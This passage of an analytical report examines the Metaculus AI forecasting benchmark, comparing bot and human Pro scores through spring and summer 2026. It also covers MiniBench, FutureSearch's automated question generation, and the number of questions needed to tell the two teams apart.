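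The fall may also be mostly chance. The drop from −8.9 to −20.0 is only about 1.7 standard errors, and the drop on binary questions is less than one. Averages over several seasons are steadier. The bots averaged about −10 in 2024, and in the first half of 2025 they averaged −12.5 on 103 binary questions and about −19 on all formats. On those figures, the new formats account for about 70% of the change. They probably did widen the measured gap, mainly through multiple-choice questions, but the data aren't enough to tell how much of that came from worse forecasting rather than bugs or the scale of the scores.

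The change in the mix of formats explains little of why the gap almost closed in spring 2026. Multiple-choice questions fell from 18% of the paired questions in the second quarter of 2025 to 9% in spring 2026. If the bots had kept their earlier score in each format, the new mix would have raised their average from −20.0 to about −18.7, but it actually rose to −1.25.

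## Shared and automated questions since autumn 2025

Between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, Metaculus also changed the tournament's calendar and the source of many of its questions. It now holds three seasons a year, in spring, summer and fall, each with $50,000 in prizes. Metaculus plans 300 to 500 questions per season and times them to match the Metaculus Cup, a contest for people similar to the 2024 Quarterly Cup.

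A four-month season lets questions run slightly longer than a quarter did. The spring 2026 questions opened between January 7 and April 15 and were about events due by the end of May. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that questions this short necessarily limit the conclusions that can be drawn. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by people with exceptional track records, but the tournament clearly can't test forecasts about 2030.

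### Sharing questions with the main site

For spring 2026, Metaculus planned to import most questions from its regular feed, so that it could compare the bots with the Community Prediction, and to write the rest specially for the bots. It names the Community Prediction as the benchmark on the season's entry page, *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*. Metaculus announced that the summer season would also mix custom and main-site questions, but did not say which would be in the majority.

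Sharing questions costs Metaculus little because users of the main site forecast them anyway, whereas it pays the Pros to forecast around 100 questions a season. The Community Prediction is also a demanding standard. It has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, and its average peer score is 14.8.

The Community Prediction's score of 14.8 isn't directly comparable to the top ten bots' average scores in spring 2026, which ranged from 13.2 to 18.9. The Community Prediction was scored against Metaculus users, while the bots were scored against other bots, including 65 Metac Bots. To find out which is better, Metaculus has to score both on the same questions at the same moment, and sharing questions makes this possible.

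Metaculus also runs the Metac Bots on most main-site questions and ranks the underlying models on a separate leaderboard, which it updates as questions resolve. It counts only forecasts from a model's first year of forecasting, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages. This ranking doesn't depend on the seasonal calendar, but it leaves out the more elaborate bots that competitors build.

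In fall 2025, the Community Prediction seems to have been the only human baseline. Metaculus lists a survey of that season's bot makers among its posts but no comparison with the Pros, and its later summaries of results skip from the second quarter of 2025 to spring 2026. The bots trailed the Pros by 20 points in the first of those periods and by about one point in the second, but the record doesn't show when they closed most of the gap. Some of the progress may have come in the fall. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review that Metaculus published in May 2026, reports that the top five bots with extra software around the model beat a plain baseline by 5 to 11 points per question in fall 2025. In earlier seasons, the choice of model had mattered most.

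### MiniBench

Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a continuous series of two-week bot contests, each with about 60 questions and $1,000 in prizes. Programs create and resolve the questions from public data, such as FRED, Google Trends, stock prices and Metaculus's own site. MiniBench has about 1,560 questions a year, more than Metaculus plans for the three main seasons combined.

An invented example shows how a program can turn a data series into a question. Suppose the template is "Will [series] be above [threshold] on [date], according to FRED?" The program picks the yield on ten-year US government bonds and finds the latest value, 4.10%. It sets the threshold at 4.20% and the date two weeks ahead, and fills in resolution criteria that point to the FRED page. On the closing date, it downloads the series again. If the new value is 4.16%, the question resolves No. Nobody has to interpret a news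 story, but the program needs a rule for holidays, when there is no new value.

Answering such a question is also mostly arithmetic, and a bot that does the arithmetic has little to gain from reading the news. If the yield typically moves by 0.06 percentage points a day, in either direction, it will typically move by 0.06 × √10 = 0.19 points over ten trading days, so the chance that it ends up more than 0.10 points higher is about 30%.

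Metaculus says that MiniBench exists to give developers quick feedback and make it easier for newcomers to start, and expects it to be slightly noisier than the main tournament. Metaculus' *MiniBench* adds that the speed somewhat reduces the length, diversity and quantity of the questions. One MiniBench can show that a bot is broken, but it has too few questions to rank the good ones. In spring 2026, with nearly 300 questions, the confidence intervals of the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide on average. With 60 questions that vary as much, they would be about 19 points wide, over three times the difference between the best and worst of those bots' average scores.

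In December 2025 Metaculus said MiniBench would eventually include questions written by language models. In May 2026 it still described the contest as fully automated but didn't mention language models, so it is unclear whether the contest includes such questions yet.

### Questions written by language models

A system from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, wrote 1,499 such questions in the fall of 2025 and resolved them the following January. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

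The system starts from 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with notes on the future revenue of large US companies. For each one, an AI agent searches the web and proposes one to seven rough questions. Without the search, models wrote questions that sounded plausible but were already out of date, such as whether a space mission would happen in 2025 when it had moved to 2026. A second agent adds precise resolution criteria. This process produced 14,073 candidate questions.

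Other agents then rated each candidate for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. The system kept only questions with the top rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left about one candidate in nine. This approach relies on it being easier to recognize a bad question than to write a good one.

To resolve a question, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro look up the answer separately. If they disagree, as they did on 131 questions, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gives an answer. FutureSearch hired an expert forecaster to check 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took an average of 13 minutes per question. At that rate, checking all 1,499 questions would have taken about eight working weeks.

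The expert decided that three of the 100 questions should have been annulled and that the system got four resolutions wrong. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions are verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolves about 95% correctly. They compare this favorably with Metaculus, which has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. But the 95% confidence interval for FutureSearch's annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the true rate may be no lower than Metaculus's. Other experts who rated 149 of the questions rejected 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

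The system also misses most of its own flawed questions. It annulled only five of the 1,499, while the expert's check suggests that about 45 should have been annulled. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. They also had trouble establishing that something obscure had not happened, such as the US Treasury adding five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because finding no report of such an event is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

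FutureSearch's main criticism of earlier automated benchmarks is that they draw on recurring data, such as weather and stock prices, and so produce questions that are highly correlated or fairly trivial. For example, questions about five different interest rates will tend to resolve together. This criticism applies to MiniBench much more than to the main tournament. Bosse and colleagues also point out that nobody should expect to beat an efficient market consistently, so whether a share price will pass some level is a poor test of skill.

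However, FutureSearch's own set has some of these problems too. One question was whether Spain's ten-year bond yield would be lower than France's on December 31, and another was whether coal would provide at least 16% of US electricity in October. The set also has 121 questions on diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Their wording differs, but a single ceasefire could settle many of them.

FutureSearch competes in the Metaculus tournament, so it is not a neutral critic. Its bot came 41st in spring 2026 because it answered only 51 questions, though its average score would have put it in the top five.

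### The spring 2026 questions

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that Metaculus asked 327 questions in spring 2026 and annulled 30 (9%). FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives a similar rate of roughly 8% for Metaculus in general, but in the first quarter of 2025 only 15 of 424 questions (3.5%) were annulled.

Metaculus annulled 29 of the 227 bot-only questions (13%) but only one of the 100 it gave to the Pros. It again drew the Pros' questions at random, apart from some constraints to space them out, but a purely random draw would include so few annulled questions less than one time in a thousand. Perhaps staff checked the Pros' questions more carefully, or the Pros noticed ambiguities early enough for someone to fix them. If so, the questions used to compare the teams had fewer flaws than the ones Metaculus used to choose the bot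 team.

About 56% of the questions were binary, 31% numeric and 13% multiple-choice, roughly the same mix as on the main site. They covered 17 categories, from elections and space to nuclear risk and cryptocurrencies. Examples included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15. Metaculus's bot software can also handle conditional questions (if one thing happens, will another?) and questions whose answer is a date, but neither type appeared in the spring or summer tournament.

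### How often the answer is No

Of the binary questions, 67% resolved No, compared with 80% in the second quarter of 2025 and about 70% on the main site. FutureSearch's questions were similar, at 71%. Those on whether a big institution would do within three months what it had announced almost always resolved No.

This matters because language models tend to overestimate the probability of Yes. FutureSearch's models gave its questions an average probability of 37% to 42%, but only 29% resolved Yes. To counter this, the Metac Bots' prompt includes a reminder that "the world changes slowly most of the time."

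How much a season's share of No answers matters depends on the kind of lean. Consider a bot that answers 40% to everything, against an opponent who always gives the true rate for the season. If 20% of questions resolve Yes, the bot's average head-to-head score is

100 × [0.2 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) + 0.8 × ln(0.60 / 0.80)] = −9.2

If 33% resolve Yes, the bot scores only −1.0, so it would seem to improve by eight points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 without changing. A bot that instead overstates the odds of every event by a factor of 1.6 scores −1.9 in the first case and −2.6 in the second, so it does slightly worse in the season with more Yes answers.

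Real bots may do some of both, so the change in the share could explain part of their 12-point improvement on binary questions, though the share among the paired questions may have been different. It can't explain their improvement on numeric questions, which have no Yes or No to lean towards.

### Three days against ninety minutes

In spring 2026, questions still opened to the bots every two hours, but each now closed after 90 minutes. The Pros had three days to forecast each of their questions, up from two in the second quarter of 2025, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of that period. Both teams could therefore use the same news, but a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update the forecast would have missed up to three days of news. In 2024, by contrast, the Pros sometimes had later information than the bots.

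Besides having more time, the Pros could still read and discuss one another's forecasts, though not the bots'. When Wilson ranked everyone individually on the paired questions, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, yet the two teams were almost level. The Pros' sharing of forecasts may help explain this. A Pro who has read the others' forecasts has already absorbed some of the team's knowledge, so taking the median adds less than it does for the bots, which work separately. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

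### How close the teams are

In spring 2026, the bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros on 99 paired questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The score had improved by almost 19 points since the second quarter of 2025, or about four standard errors, which is far too large a change to be luck. Whether the Pros were still ahead is much less clear, because the interval includes zero.

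The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions. If each team were equally likely to win any given question, a split that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the bots tended to win by larger margins, and this pattern can arise even when neither team is better. For example, if the Pros give an event a 5% chance and the bots give it 8%, the Pros win by 3 points if it doesn't happen, and the bots win by 47 if it does. If the true chance is 6.4%, the two forecasts are equally good on average, although the Pros win about 94% of the time. So the Pros may have won more questions only because they were more confident.

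The scores also varied much less from question to question in spring 2026. The confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 18 points, down from 42 in the second quarter of 2025. The bots' forecasts may have become more like the Pros', or the questions may have been easier, which would lead both teams to give nearly the same confident answers. The new 20% limit on numeric bins may also have contributed a little.

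The summer season gave almost the same result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team, and only four of the ten Pros beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie depends on Metaculus selecting the good ones. The reported p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and an interval from roughly −6.5 to 6. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. Weighted by precision, the two seasons average about −1, with an interval from −4 to 2.

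Settling a difference this small would take many more questions. The spring interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Narrowing it to ±1.25, just enough to separate the spring score from zero, would take

99 × (3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 830 questions

FutureSearch gives a similar figure of more than 1,000 hard questions to distinguish a good forecaster from a great one. With about 100 paired questions a season, Metaculus would need eight seasons, or nearly three years. If scores vary as much as they did in summer, it would need about three times as long. The bots would change during that time, so the final average wouldn't describe any one generation.

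The next results probably won't appear until 2027. Metaculus has scheduled the fall 2026 Cup to run until January 1, 2027, and the bot season normally follows the same calendar. The summer results came out three months after the summer season ended.
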